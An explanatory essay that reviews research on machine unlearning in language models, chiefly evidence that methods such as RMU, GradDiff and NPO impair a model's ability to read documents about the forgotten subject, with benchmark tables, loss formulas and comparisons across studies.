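# How well unlearned language models can use documents on the subject they forgot

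## What should an unlearned model do with a document about what it forgot?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned a chosen part of its training material. For a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that material is text, such as a private person's details, a novel still in copyright or papers on dangerous viruses. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Since about 2016, engineers and policymakers have looked to unlearning as a way to honour that right (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). Machine-learning researchers often take the rule to cover models trained on the data too, though that reading is open to dispute.

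Suppose a company trained its chatbot on text that included a woman's income record, then made the chatbot unlearn the record at her request. Later, when applying for a mortgage, she pastes the same record into the chatbot and asks for a summary. She already has the document and chose to share it, so she would reasonably expect the chatbot to summarize it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of request, with users' own records and copyrighted book chapters as motivating examples. It found that current unlearning methods often damage a model's ability to use such a document, even when the prompt contains the answer to a question word for word.

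### Weights and prompts

A language model computes its answer from its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that are adjusted during training. They hold whatever the model can recall unaided, but nobody can look up a fact in them like an entry in a file. The prompt is the text the model receives when someone uses it, including the user's question, any instructions and any documents. Adding a document to the prompt doesn't change the weights. Researchers call the ability to pick up new facts and tasks from the prompt in-context learning.

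Many products fill the prompt automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The woman's record could therefore reach the model without her pasting it in, for example if her bank runs an assistant that looks up customer files. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's "knowledge" broadly enough to include what the weights store, what the prompt supplies, and what a retrieval system could fetch.

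Some techniques called unlearning filter a model's inputs or outputs and leave the weights unchanged. The damage to reading that Peng and colleagues describe comes from the larger group of methods, which alter the weights.

### How unlearning works

The woman's income can't be deleted from a model like a row from a database, because no particular weight holds it. The dependable way to remove her record is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which for a large model is usually far too expensive to do for each request.

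The forget set F is the part of the training data S whose content the model should no longer recall. The retain set is the rest of S, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The retrained model is one trained from scratch without F. An unlearning method starts with the original model, trained on all of S, and tries to match the retrained model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute that retraining takes.

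Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a small, controlled version of this problem that much of the field now uses. Their motivating case is a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. To imitate it, they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained an existing language model further on these. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since no real text mentions these people, a model could only have learned about them from the further training. Producing a retrained model therefore takes little compute, because researchers can train the same starting model on only the remaining authors.

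The six unlearning methods that Peng and colleagues tested on this benchmark fall into four families.

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a piece of text. Gradient ascent, the oldest unlearning method, raises the loss on the forget set, so the model gets worse at producing the forgotten answers. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the method as notoriously unstable at scale and prone to damaging unrelated abilities. A common remedy is to continue ordinary training on the retain set at the same time.

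Preference training builds on techniques that teach chatbots to favour some replies over others. *Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, treats each answer to be forgotten as a rejected reply and pushes its probability below what a frozen copy of the original model gives it. According to Lizzo and Heck, this slows the collapse that gradient ascent tends to cause.

Another family of methods changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text and passes to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while text from the retain set produces much the same activations as before. In effect, this scrambles the activations whenever the forgotten material comes up.

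Finally, relabelling trains the model on replacements for the original targets. UNDIAL keeps the forgotten questions but trains the model towards altered probabilities for each next word. An earlier method replaced the expressions specific to a text with generic ones and trained the model on the substitutes.

### What the retrained model could do

The retrained model was not trained on the woman's record, but chatbots routinely summarise text they were not trained on, such as an email written that morning. So when asked what the woman earned, the retrained model should answer correctly if the record is in its prompt and fail or guess otherwise.

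If unlearning aims to reproduce the retrained model's behaviour, an unlearned model should no longer recite her income from memory, but it should still be able to find the figure in a document that contains it. The retrained model can do this without ever having been trained on her record, so an unlearned model that can't has been damaged in a way that thorough forgetting doesn't require.

This argument rests on an assumption about what models can do with unseen material, and an experiment with fairly large models supports it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents about dual-use biology, meaning research with legitimate purposes that could also help someone make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training. On multiple-choice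 questions about the filtered subject, the model trained with this filter scored 35%, against 43% for a model trained on everything. In a harder format, where the model never sees the options side by side, it scored 24%, about the same as guessing, against 36% for the model trained on everything.

The researchers then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They gave their own models each question alone (closed-book) and with a passage containing the answer (open-book). Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book test.

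That is close to the experiment one would want, but the filter was imperfect, so "never saw the subject" is only approximately true. The researchers also asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial, so the result is good evidence about finding a stated fact and weaker evidence about harder tasks, such as following a long technical argument.

The second reservation points to a limit in the argument itself. The standard implies that an unlearned model should read as well as the retrained model, which may read slightly less well than the original because the original could also draw on memory. For one person's income record the difference should be negligible, because the language of payslips and tax forms occurs throughout the retain set. If a developer removes an entire field, a paper may contain terms that were absent from the retrained model's training data,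 and some loss of comprehension would then be consistent with the standard. Peng and colleagues compare reading before and after unlearning. With a forget set of a few invented authors, this is a fair substitute for comparison with a retrained model, but it would become less fair as the forgotten subject grew.

Bogen and colleagues question the retrained standard more generally. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining deals only with information directly observable in the training data. A retrained model may still generalise from the rest of its data and produce things resembling what it never saw. They also point out that the choice of what to forget can be arbitrary. A developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. These are serious problems for anyone who wants a guarantee about outputs,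 but they barely affect the point about reading, because a retrained model learns to read from the retain set wherever the developer draws the boundary, unless the forget set includes most of the language.

The conclusion does not depend on having a retrained model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes full retraining as generally infeasible for these systems and restates the goal without it. The model should stop memorising the content of the forget set and preserve everything else. Summarising a pasted page requires no memory of the page, so the ability to summarise it is among the things the model should preserve.

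### Erasing data and preventing harm

People also use unlearning for a purpose quite different from removing private records, and the case for preserving the model's ability to use documents on the forgotten subject is much weaker there.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish unlearning for privacy from unlearning for content regulation. Unlearning for privacy targets a definite subset of the training data, and it succeeds if nobody can distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without that subset. In unlearning for content regulation, the developer starts from something the model should be unable to do, such as help with a biological weapon, and tries to remove whatever knowledge makes it possible, regardless of which training documents it came from.

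Most copyright requests resemble the privacy case because they require removing a particular work from the model. But copyright law also concerns what a model produces, and Bogen and colleagues explain that American courts examine whether an output is substantially similar to the protected work. A reader who pastes in a chapter and asks for its main points is therefore in a different position from one who asks for the same chapter with a few words changed.

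How a model should treat a document depends on why it was made to forget the subject. When the aim is to erase particular data, a model retrained without the data is a sensible target, and the woman should get her summary. When the aim is to prevent harm, matching a model that never studied the subject may not be enough, because such a model can still follow a dangerous paper that a user gives it. Shumailov and colleagues call the return of knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning", and they exclude privacy from their argument about it. O'Brien and colleagues also treat the good open-book results of their filtered models as a gap that other safeguards need to fill. But they see a use for the ability when a company keeps control of its model, since the company could let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive biology.

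Researchers reuse unlearning methods across the two settings even when the aims differ. RMU came out of research on malicious use, where a developer might want the model to produce gibberish when given a page about weaponising a virus. Peng and colleagues ran the same method on TOFU's invented authors, whose biographies are harmless, so gibberish in response to them is a fault.

### What the usual scores leave out

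If unlearning damages a model's reading, the standard tests could not have detected it because of how researchers built them.

TOFU reports two main numbers. One of them, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the retrained model on the forget set. For each question, Maini and colleagues average the probabilities that a model gives to several wrong answers and divide by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusting for length. They then use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of these ratios in the two models. Forget quality is the test's p-value. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which like TOFU is a source of common baselines, counts any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

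Model utility covers the rest, combining three measures of answer quality on each of three sets of questions: the retained invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single poor result lowers it sharply.

Both numbers rest on quantities of the form P(a | q), the probability of an answer a given a question q, or on answers that the model generates from q alone. Reading involves P(a | q, c), where c is a document in the prompt, and neither number takes c into account. Two unlearned models could therefore respond identically to every benchmark question and receive the same scores, even if one summarises a pasted biography and the other just repeats a single syllable. TOFU provides a retrained model against which an unlearned model's reading could be compared, but its protocol compares the two only on questions without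 a document.

Researchers commonly test for hazardous knowledge by giving a model multiple-choice questions before and after unlearning and looking for a fall in the score. Similar testing has continued in recent work. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project to standardise the field, compared eight methods on ten metrics. Peng and colleagues list it among the evaluations that test direct recall and miss the case where the prompt supplies the information. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports forget quality, model utility and word overlap with the reference answers.

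Peng and colleagues address this by asking every forget-set question twice. The direct question comes with no supporting text and tests recall. One example asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956. The contextual question repeats the direct one after a passage that contains the answer, here a sentence giving the name as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, with an instruction to answer from that passage. They use the term "contextual utility" for a model's ability to use forgotten information when the prompt supplies it. A model that has properly unlearned the author should get the direct question wrong and the contextual question right.

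## How much reading ability is lost when the answer is in the prompt?

The loss depends mostly on the unlearning method. When Peng and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, some unlearned models got almost every question right and others got none.

### How the test worked

The forget set was TOFU's 5% version, which has 200 questions about ten invented authors. Peng and colleagues used two chat models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma-2B-IT (about 2 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion). They started from versions that had learned about all 200 authors in TOFU and applied each unlearning method for 20 epochs, or passes over the forget set. TOFU's own protocol stops at five, but they ran longer to give every method time to settle.

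In the contextual questions, the passage is normally TOFU's own reference answer, word for word.

They scored the replies in two ways. ROUGE-L measures similarity in wording, based on the longest series of words that a reply shares with the reference answer in the same order, allowing gaps. The judge score depends on meaning. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and marks the reply 1 if it conveys the same essential facts and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of replies marked 1.

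To check the judge, a person independently marked 120 of the replies and agreed with it on 117 (97.5%). The judge accepted 54 replies and the person accepted 51, so the judge was more lenient in all three disagreements. Only one person did this marking, but an error of this size couldn't explain the differences below.

### The scores

Besides the six methods already introduced, the Gemma results include two later additions. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which NPO adapts, trains the model to prefer some other reply to the forgotten one. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. For Qwen, Peng and colleagues tabulated only the three methods that best combined forgetting with model utility, TOFU's summary score for everything outside the forget set.

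| Model | Method | Direct questions (lower is better) | Contextual questions (higher is better) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | SimNPO | 0.375 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | DPO | 0.135 | 0.555 | 0.475 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | PDU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | GradDiff | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
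| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Both columns of question scores are judge scores. Peng and colleagues report losses on Gemma of 15.5% to 100% for their original six methods. If UNDIAL's score of 0.82 is the 15.5% loss, the original model presumably scored about 0.97, which is close to perfect.

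RMU is the most worrying case. After unlearning with RMU, Gemma got none of the 200 questions right, even with the answer in the prompt. RMU's scores on this test also fell to zero when the forget set was 1% of the authors, which is just two people, and when it was 10%. By the usual standards, though, RMU was the best method tested, since Gemma recalled nothing about the forgotten authors and kept the highest utility in the table. A developer who looked only at those two numbers would choose it.

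The zero for GradDiff is less informative, because its utility of 0.42 suggests that the method damaged the model more generally. Plain gradient ascent reduced utility nearly to zero. That model can do very little, so we would expect it to fail at reading about ten particular authors, as it did.

The paper's claim that unlearning methods "consistently degrade" contextual utility is too strong for some of these results. Qwen scored 0.97 after UNDIAL, so it can have lost very little. Gemma scored 0.94 after SimNPO, about six questions short of the original model's likely score. Peng and colleagues give no margins of error for the table, but with 200 questions, chance could move a score near 0.8 by about 0.05 in either direction. The difference between 0.81 and 0.82 is well within that range, but DPO's 0.555 is too far below both for chance to explain.

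The choice of epoch may also make the methods look slightly better than they are. For each method, Peng and colleagues report the earliest epoch at which forgetting, reading and utility had all come within 0.01 of their best values. A developer who stopped at another epoch could end up with a model that is worse at reading.

### What the wrong answers look like

Peng and colleagues picked one question at random and printed Gemma's reply to it after each of the six original methods. The question was how Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti brings his native Kuwait into his French-focused writings. According to the passage, he draws on elements of Middle Eastern culture and his experiences of growing up in Kuwait City.

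| Method | Reply | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Restates the passage, with small additions | Yes |
| NPO | Starts with Middle Eastern culture, then drifts into "the quality of his Gulf-Fieber" | No |
| DPO | The single word "patrie", French for homeland | No |
| GradDiff | Pieces of the right answer, broken up by stray characters | No |
| Gradient ascent | The letter n, repeated | No |
| RMU | The syllable "den", repeated | No |

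When the passage said that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, the NPO model placed her childhood in Tokyo and said Japan's active geology had shaped her books. The UNDIAL model correctly named Karachi but added that her mother was an environmental scientist, which the passage doesn't mention. This one example can't show how common each kind of failure is. The NPO model got about four in five questions right overall, and the UNDIAL model failed on other questions.

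RMU has a much worse score, but a deployed model that contradicts one document in five in fluent prose might cause more trouble than one that obviously breaks. If the woman applying for a mortgage pasted in her income record and got back a string of repeated syllables, she would see that something was wrong and read the record herself. She might not notice a wrong salary in a fluent summary, and it could end up in her application.

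The examples for RMU are also inconsistent. Peng and colleagues show in two tables how Gemma replied after RMU to the same direct question, which asks for Al-Kuwaiti's full name. In one table the reply is a fluent sentence with an invented name, Samina Al-Akhdar, and in the other it's a jumble of word fragments. The replies may come from different epochs or runs, but Peng and colleagues don't explain the difference.

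The judge score of zero is consistent with two explanations. If the model answers direct questions in fluent but false sentences and produces gibberish only when it also gets a passage, then the passage triggers the failure. If it produces gibberish either way, then it can't say anything coherent about the author, and adding a passage doesn't help.

### Does stronger forgetting mean worse reading?

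On Gemma, the methods that forgot more also seemed to lose more reading ability. SimNPO and UNDIAL forgot the least, as measured by direct questions, and had the best contextual scores. DPO forgot more and did worse on reading. The three methods that removed every direct answer also removed every contextual one. If thorough forgetting always had to reduce reading ability, developers would have to choose how much of each they wanted.

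The zeros are weak evidence for such a trade-off. A model that produces nonsense whenever a forgotten author comes up will fail both kinds of question for the same reason, so its two scores aren't independent evidence. A direct score of zero also goes beyond ideal forgetting, which would remove only the model's memory of the authors. A retrained model would presumably still get a few direct questions right by guessing. For example, someone who knew only that a novelist came from Kuwait could guess that he draws on Middle Eastern culture.

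Leftover memory also distorts the comparison among the better readers. After UNDIAL, Gemma still answered 39% of the direct questions, or about 78 of the 200, without a passage. If it also got those 78 right with the passage, about 86 of its 164 correct contextual answers came from the 122 questions it had forgotten, a success rate of 70%. The same calculation gives 124 of 162 forgotten questions, or 77%, for NPO and 113 of 125, or 90%, for SimNPO. By this estimate, Gemma forgot considerably more after NPO than after UNDIAL and read no worse.

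A different dataset gives clearer evidence. PISTOL consists of invented contracts, and *TULIP* (2026), which tests another unlearning method on it, describes a version with 20 contracts among 24 parties and 20 questions about each contract. Unlike TOFU's authors, who have nothing to do with each other, the parties to these contracts are linked. Peng and colleagues made Gemma forget the sales contracts between companies A and B in one experiment, and those between A and C in another. These are the judge scores:

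| Method | A and B, direct | A and B, contextual | A and C, direct | A and C, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| NPO | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three methods removed nearly all recall of the contracts, so they can be compared at about the same strength of forgetting. But their reading scores range from zero to 0.95, so the choice of method clearly matters a good deal apart from how much the model forgets. UNDIAL, which removed too little knowledge on TOFU, removed almost all recall here, and the model still read well.

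The PISTOL experiments appear to use only 20 questions each, since every judge score is a multiple of 0.05. If so, UNDIAL answered 37 of 40 contextual questions correctly across the two experiments, and NPO answered 28. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, but the exact scores are rough because a single question changes a score by 0.05.

The PISTOL results also show why the judge score is the better measure. After NPO, Gemma's replies to direct questions about A and B had a ROUGE-L score of 0.79 but a judge score of zero. Peng and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini to expand PISTOL's short answers into full sentences, so a reply could presumably match most of the sentence and still get the key fact wrong. On TOFU, ROUGE-L was instead the lower score. After UNDIAL, Qwen conveyed the right facts 97% of the time but had a contextual ROUGE-L of only 0.59, because it tended to put them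 in its own words.

There could still be a trade-off between forgetting and reading ability within a single method. NPO might well damage reading more as a developer applies it more strongly, and comparisons between methods can't test that. But Peng and colleagues also found that adding a training term for contextual questions restored most of the lost reading ability with little change in forgetting, which would be hard to explain if forgetting and the loss of reading ability were tightly linked.

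### How much an easy test can show

The contextual questions are very easy. In the example about Al-Kuwaiti's full name, the passage is almost the question reworded as a statement, and a program that repeated every passage back would get a perfect score. Peng and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a user may well paste in the text the model was made to forget. That is realistic, but most people who paste in a chapter want more than one sentence copied from it.

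The test only requires a model to repeat a sentence it has just received, so failing it is enough to show a serious problem. A score of 0.97 shows only that the model can find and restate a fact, which is little evidence that it could summarise ten pages. NPO and UNDIAL did score lower on Gemma when the passages were longer and less direct.

Memory also complicates the comparison with the original model. That model had learned the authors' biographies, so it could have answered many contextual questions without using the passage. Some of the drop after unlearning might therefore be lost memory, which is the intended effect, but probably only a little. A retrained model should copy from the passage about as easily as the original, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on open-book questions about a subject they had barely seen. Changing a fact in the passage would still be a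 cleaner check, because memory and reading would then give different answers.

All the contextual questions are about forgotten authors, and the model utility questions come without passages, so we can't tell from the scores whether a model has lost the ability to read about these ten people in particular or has become worse at reading in general.

Peng and colleagues also tested only small models, with at most 8 billion weights, because of the cost of computing. Most people use far more capable systems. NPO and UNDIAL did less damage to Qwen than to the smaller Gemma. Size might explain the difference, but the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, and RMU left both almost unable to answer.

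### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, nobody outside the original team appears to have repeated the contextual questions. The nearest independent evidence comes from research on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web search. When an agent looks up a fact it was made to forget, the search result goes into its prompt, and the agent has to read that result to answer correctly.

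In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and the part of the MUSE benchmark on the Harry Potter books. Their agents could search the web and a local database of relevant passages. They treated a correct answer as a leak, but the same scores show how well an unlearned model uses text it finds. The table compares original models with versions unlearned by NPO, using each benchmark's measure of how much of the forgotten material appears in the replies.

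| Benchmark and model | Original, no tools | NPO, no tools | Original, with tools | NPO, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 44.6 | 74.6 | 68.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 35.1 | 67.6 | 61.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 28.3 | 86.7 | 86.0 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 9.7 | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 32.9 |

With tools, the unlearned models scored a little below the originals in four of the five comparisons. In the fifth, the smallest model scored almost a third lower than the original on Harry Potter. These results roughly fit the moderate loss that Peng and colleagues found for NPO. Gradient ascent did more damage on RWKU, lowering the Qwen-3-4B agent's score from 74.6 to 61.1, but this was far less than the total collapse on TOFU. It had also removed much less knowledge than on TOFU, since the model still scored 45.8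 without tools.

These scores are at best a rough measure of reading ability, because they also depend on whether the agent searches, whether it finds the right page and what the model still remembers. Chen and colleagues found that unlearned models generally used tools more often on forgotten subjects, which could hide a loss of reading ability. On RWKU's plain questions, the unlearned Qwen-3-8B agent scored 92.9, compared with 67.9 for the original. Unlearning is unlikely to have made it a better reader, so a likelier explanation is that it searched more often where the original answered from memory.

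Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, came closer to the original experiment in one respect, because they used TOFU's 5% forget set and one of their two models was Qwen3-8B. They gave unlearned models a store of notes, a search tool or both. According to their main diagram, neither the notes nor the search tool ever contained the forgotten facts, but other parts of the paper suggest that both covered all the TOFU authors. If the diagram is right, the models had nothing to read about the forgotten authors, so the experiment can't measure how well they could use such information.

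In Lin and colleagues' tests, the six unlearned models' average score on retained authors rose from 34.9 to 56.8 when the notes were available, measured by word overlap with the reference answers. The models could evidently still use text about people they hadn't been made to forget. With the search tool alone, scores fell on retained and forgotten authors alike, and Qwen often returned an empty reply. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their totals whether a model failed to use the tool or failed to find or use the right text. They tested NPO and two variants of gradient ascent but not RMU, and Chen and colleagues didn't test RMU either, so neither study can confirm or contradict the near-total failure that RMU produced on TOFU.

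## Why does forgetting a fact damage reading about it?

A model uses the same weights to recall facts and to read passages, so training that stops it from recalling an answer can also stop it from finding that answer in a passage. Peng and colleagues argue that unlearning changes how the model processes the forgotten words, or how readily it produces them, in every prompt where they appear. They infer this from the losses that each method minimises and leave further theoretical analysis to later work. The closest experiments by other groups support part of this explanation, mainly for RMU, but they test how unlearned models respond to a forgotten name in a question, with no passage to read.

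### Making the answer less likely

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, changes the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_GD = E_F[log p(a | q)] − E_R[log p(a | q)]

Here q is a question, a is its reference answer, and p(a | q) is the current model's probability of giving that answer. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set, respectively. Minimising the first term makes the forgotten answers less likely. The second term has a minus sign, so minimising it makes the retained answers more likely.

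NPO compares the current model with p₀, a frozen copy of the original. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is

L_NPO = E_F[log(1 + (p(a | q) / p₀(a | q))^τ)]

The developer chooses τ, a positive number that controls how quickly the downward push fades. With τ = 1, the push on log p falls to less than a fifth of its initial strength once the answer has become ten times less likely than it was. Gradient difference keeps pushing log p down with the same force however low it gets. That may be part of the reason why Gemma could still answer most contextual questions after NPO but none after GradDiff. (In Peng and colleagues' appendix, the signs in the first loss and the ratio in the second are the wrong way round. Minimising the printed versions would make the forgotten answers more likely, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

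Neither loss includes a passage, so training directly lowers only p(a | q), the probability of answer a given question q. Reading depends on p(a | q, c), where c is the text in the prompt. Since the same weights produce both probabilities, lowering one can easily lower the other. The retain term does little to prevent this, because the retained examples in TOFU are also questions and answers without passages. A model could therefore lose the ability to read about the forgotten authors without increasing its training loss.

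Peng and colleagues propose a different cause for each unlearning method. They think gradient difference corrupts the activations of the forgotten words, so the model can't use those words as evidence when they appear in a prompt. They argue that NPO teaches the model to avoid the answer itself, even when the prompt states it.

The second route may work word by word, because a language model writes an answer one word at a time. p(a | q) is the product of the probabilities of the individual words, each given the question and the words before it. Unlearning the name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti therefore makes "Al-Kuwaiti" less likely after "Basil Mahfouz", and a model that copies the name from a passage has to produce the same word after the same two words. This would explain why even copying can fail, but testing it would require measuring word-by-word probabilities with and without the passage,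 which Peng and colleagues don't do.

### When the penalty is too large

An invented example shows how a method can remove a model's memory of a fact and either preserve or destroy its ability to use a document about that fact, depending on how strongly the method is applied. The example uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the right answer. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of one half, and the contributions of independent pieces of evidence add.

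Suppose the original model assigns log-odds of 2 to an answer from memory, and a supporting passage adds 6. Unlearning then subtracts the same penalty with or without the passage. A retrained model has no memory of the fact and can only guess, so it starts at −3.

| Model | Log-odds without passage | Probability | Log-odds with passage | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.88 | 8 | over 0.99 |
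| Retrained | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Unlearned, penalty of 5 | −3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Unlearned, penalty of 9 | −7 | 0.001 | −1 | 0.27 |

A penalty of 5 is enough for the unlearned model to match the retrained one on both questions. A penalty of 9 makes the answer far less likely than if the model had never seen the fact, and the passage can't make up the difference.

A direct question would hardly reveal the problem. The model will answer wrongly nearly every time whether the probability of the correct answer is 0.05 or 0.001, so a judge score near zero can't show whether a method has lowered that probability to the target or far below it. TOFU's forget quality could, because it compares probabilities.

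The example assumes that the passage still adds 6 after unlearning. If unlearning damages the model's processing of the passage, that number falls too. If the penalty is 5 and the passage adds only 1, the probability with the passage is 0.12. Reducing the penalty would fix the first kind of failure but not this one, because the model would still get very little from the passage.

### Why relabelling may do less damage

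UNDIAL's training has a definite end point. As *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) describes it, the method takes the original model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next word, and lowers the forgotten word's score by a fixed amount β. It then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. Lowering a word's logit by β lowers its log-odds by exactly β, so β corresponds directly to the penalty in the example. Once the model matches the new probabilities, further training doesn't push the word down any more. Gradient difference and NPO have no such end point, because their losses keep falling as the answer's probability approaches zero.

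Peng and colleagues give a similar reason for UNDIAL's better contextual scores. They say UNDIAL guides the model towards different behaviour, while the other methods penalise the forgotten content and may also penalise prompts that contain it.

Models unlearned with UNDIAL could read better simply because they forget less. On TOFU, their direct scores stayed above the retrained model's, so UNDIAL's penalty was too small. SimNPO is a problem for the relabelling explanation because it penalises the forgotten answers much as NPO does, yet Gemma read better after SimNPO than after UNDIAL, at almost the same level of recall. In that comparison, weak forgetting explains good reading at least as well as relabelling does.

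UNDIAL's lead over NPO on the PISTOL contracts is better evidence of a real advantage, because both methods removed nearly all recall there, but it doesn't show the cause. Training several models with different values of β would help identify it, because under the fixed-penalty account, reading should stay good up to some value of β and then decline.

### Scrambling the activations

RMU works on the activations at one chosen layer of the network, usually an early or middle one, and leaves the answer's probability out of its loss altogether:

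L_RMU = E_F[‖h(x) − c·u‖²] + α · E_R[‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²]

In this formula x is a piece of text, h(x) is the current model's activation for it at the chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the developer draws once and then keeps fixed. The number c sets how far along that direction the target lies, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets. The double bars mean the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. Minimising the loss moves forgotten text towards the point c·u and keeps retained text where it was. (The c here is a number, unrelated to the passage c above.)

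When forgotten text comes back in a prompt, it passes through the same early layers and ends up near the same point. Later layers receive only what the chosen layer passes on, not the original words. Shkabrii and colleagues split the first term into a part that moves the average activation to the target and a part that shrinks the differences between activations. Reading depends on those differences. Their example is a forgotten author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If both parents' activations reach c·u, the model has to answer questions about them the same way, either with the same job or with none. A passage that states both jobs would not help, because its words would also have moved to c·u.

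Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, derived how this should affect the model's output. They assume that after successful unlearning every word of a forgotten text has the activation c·u + ε, where ε is small random noise. If g is all the layers after the chosen one and W is the final step that turns activations into logits, the logits for the next word are approximately W·g(c·u), plus a term that depends on the noise. The main term doesn't depend on the text, so the logits should be much the same whatever the text says. Dang and colleagues therefore expect low confidence and wrong or nonsensical replies.

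That matches the repeated syllables that Gemma produced after RMU, but the result depends on an assumption that doesn't always hold. Dang and colleagues found that the forgotten text doesn't reach the target when its activations are longer than c, which makes RMU less effective at middle and late layers. Their derivation also covers only forgotten text on its own, whereas a contextual question mixes it with ordinary words such as "answer the question". And if every forgotten text led to exactly the same point, the gibberish would probably be the same each time, but Peng and colleagues' examples include a string of "den", another of "sb" and a third that alternates between "des" and "demon". These may come from different training runs, however.

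The passage's exact wording doesn't seem to trigger the failure. In one example, Gemma produced gibberish after RMU whether the passage gave Al-Kuwaiti's name in the original words, in a reworded sentence, or with its three parts as separate clues. When Peng and colleagues replaced all the passages with longer paragraphs written by GPT-4o-mini, the judge score was 0.01, or about two right answers out of 200. But the questions stayed the same, so the trigger could be in the passage, the question or both.

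### One word can be enough

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that individual words can trigger the failure. They built SUITE, a dataset for testing whether unlearning removes a real topic without affecting related ones. One topic was the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch. For one experiment, they unlearned the disaster from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about 3 billion weights. They used a reduced training set, with direct questions about the disaster in the forget set and material on other space missions in the retain set.

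They then asked ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in another context, such as which American company makes the muscle car of that name. After RMU, the model produced gibberish on all ten. When they wrote the word in lowercase, it gave plausible-looking answers. It correctly answered "Dodge" to the question about the car, but many of its other answers were wrong.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and capitalising a word can change how it is split into tokens. Peleg and colleagues infer that RMU had created a filter triggered by the capitalised form of the word rather than by its meaning.

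The same model's results on the disaster itself support that inference. Before unlearning, it recalled 92% of the chosen facts when the question named Challenger. RMU reduced this to 4%. But when Peleg and colleagues also counted questions that described the disaster without naming it, the model still recalled 80% of the facts. When they reversed the questions, so that "Challenger" was the answer and no longer appeared in the prompt, it recalled every fact. RMU evidently left most of the knowledge in place and blocked answers to prompts that contained the name.

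A passage about a forgotten subject will normally repeat its names many times, so a filter like this would seriously obstruct reading. But the ten questions concern one word in one small model, and none came with a passage. "Challenger" also appeared only in the forget set, which made a filter on that word likely. TOFU's invented authors are unrelated, so the full names of the forgotten ones presumably also appear only in the forget set. In PISTOL, however, company A has contracts with several other companies, so its name should remain in the retain set. RMU still reduced reading about the contracts between A and C to zero, so a filter on names that occur only in the forget set can't be the whole explanation.

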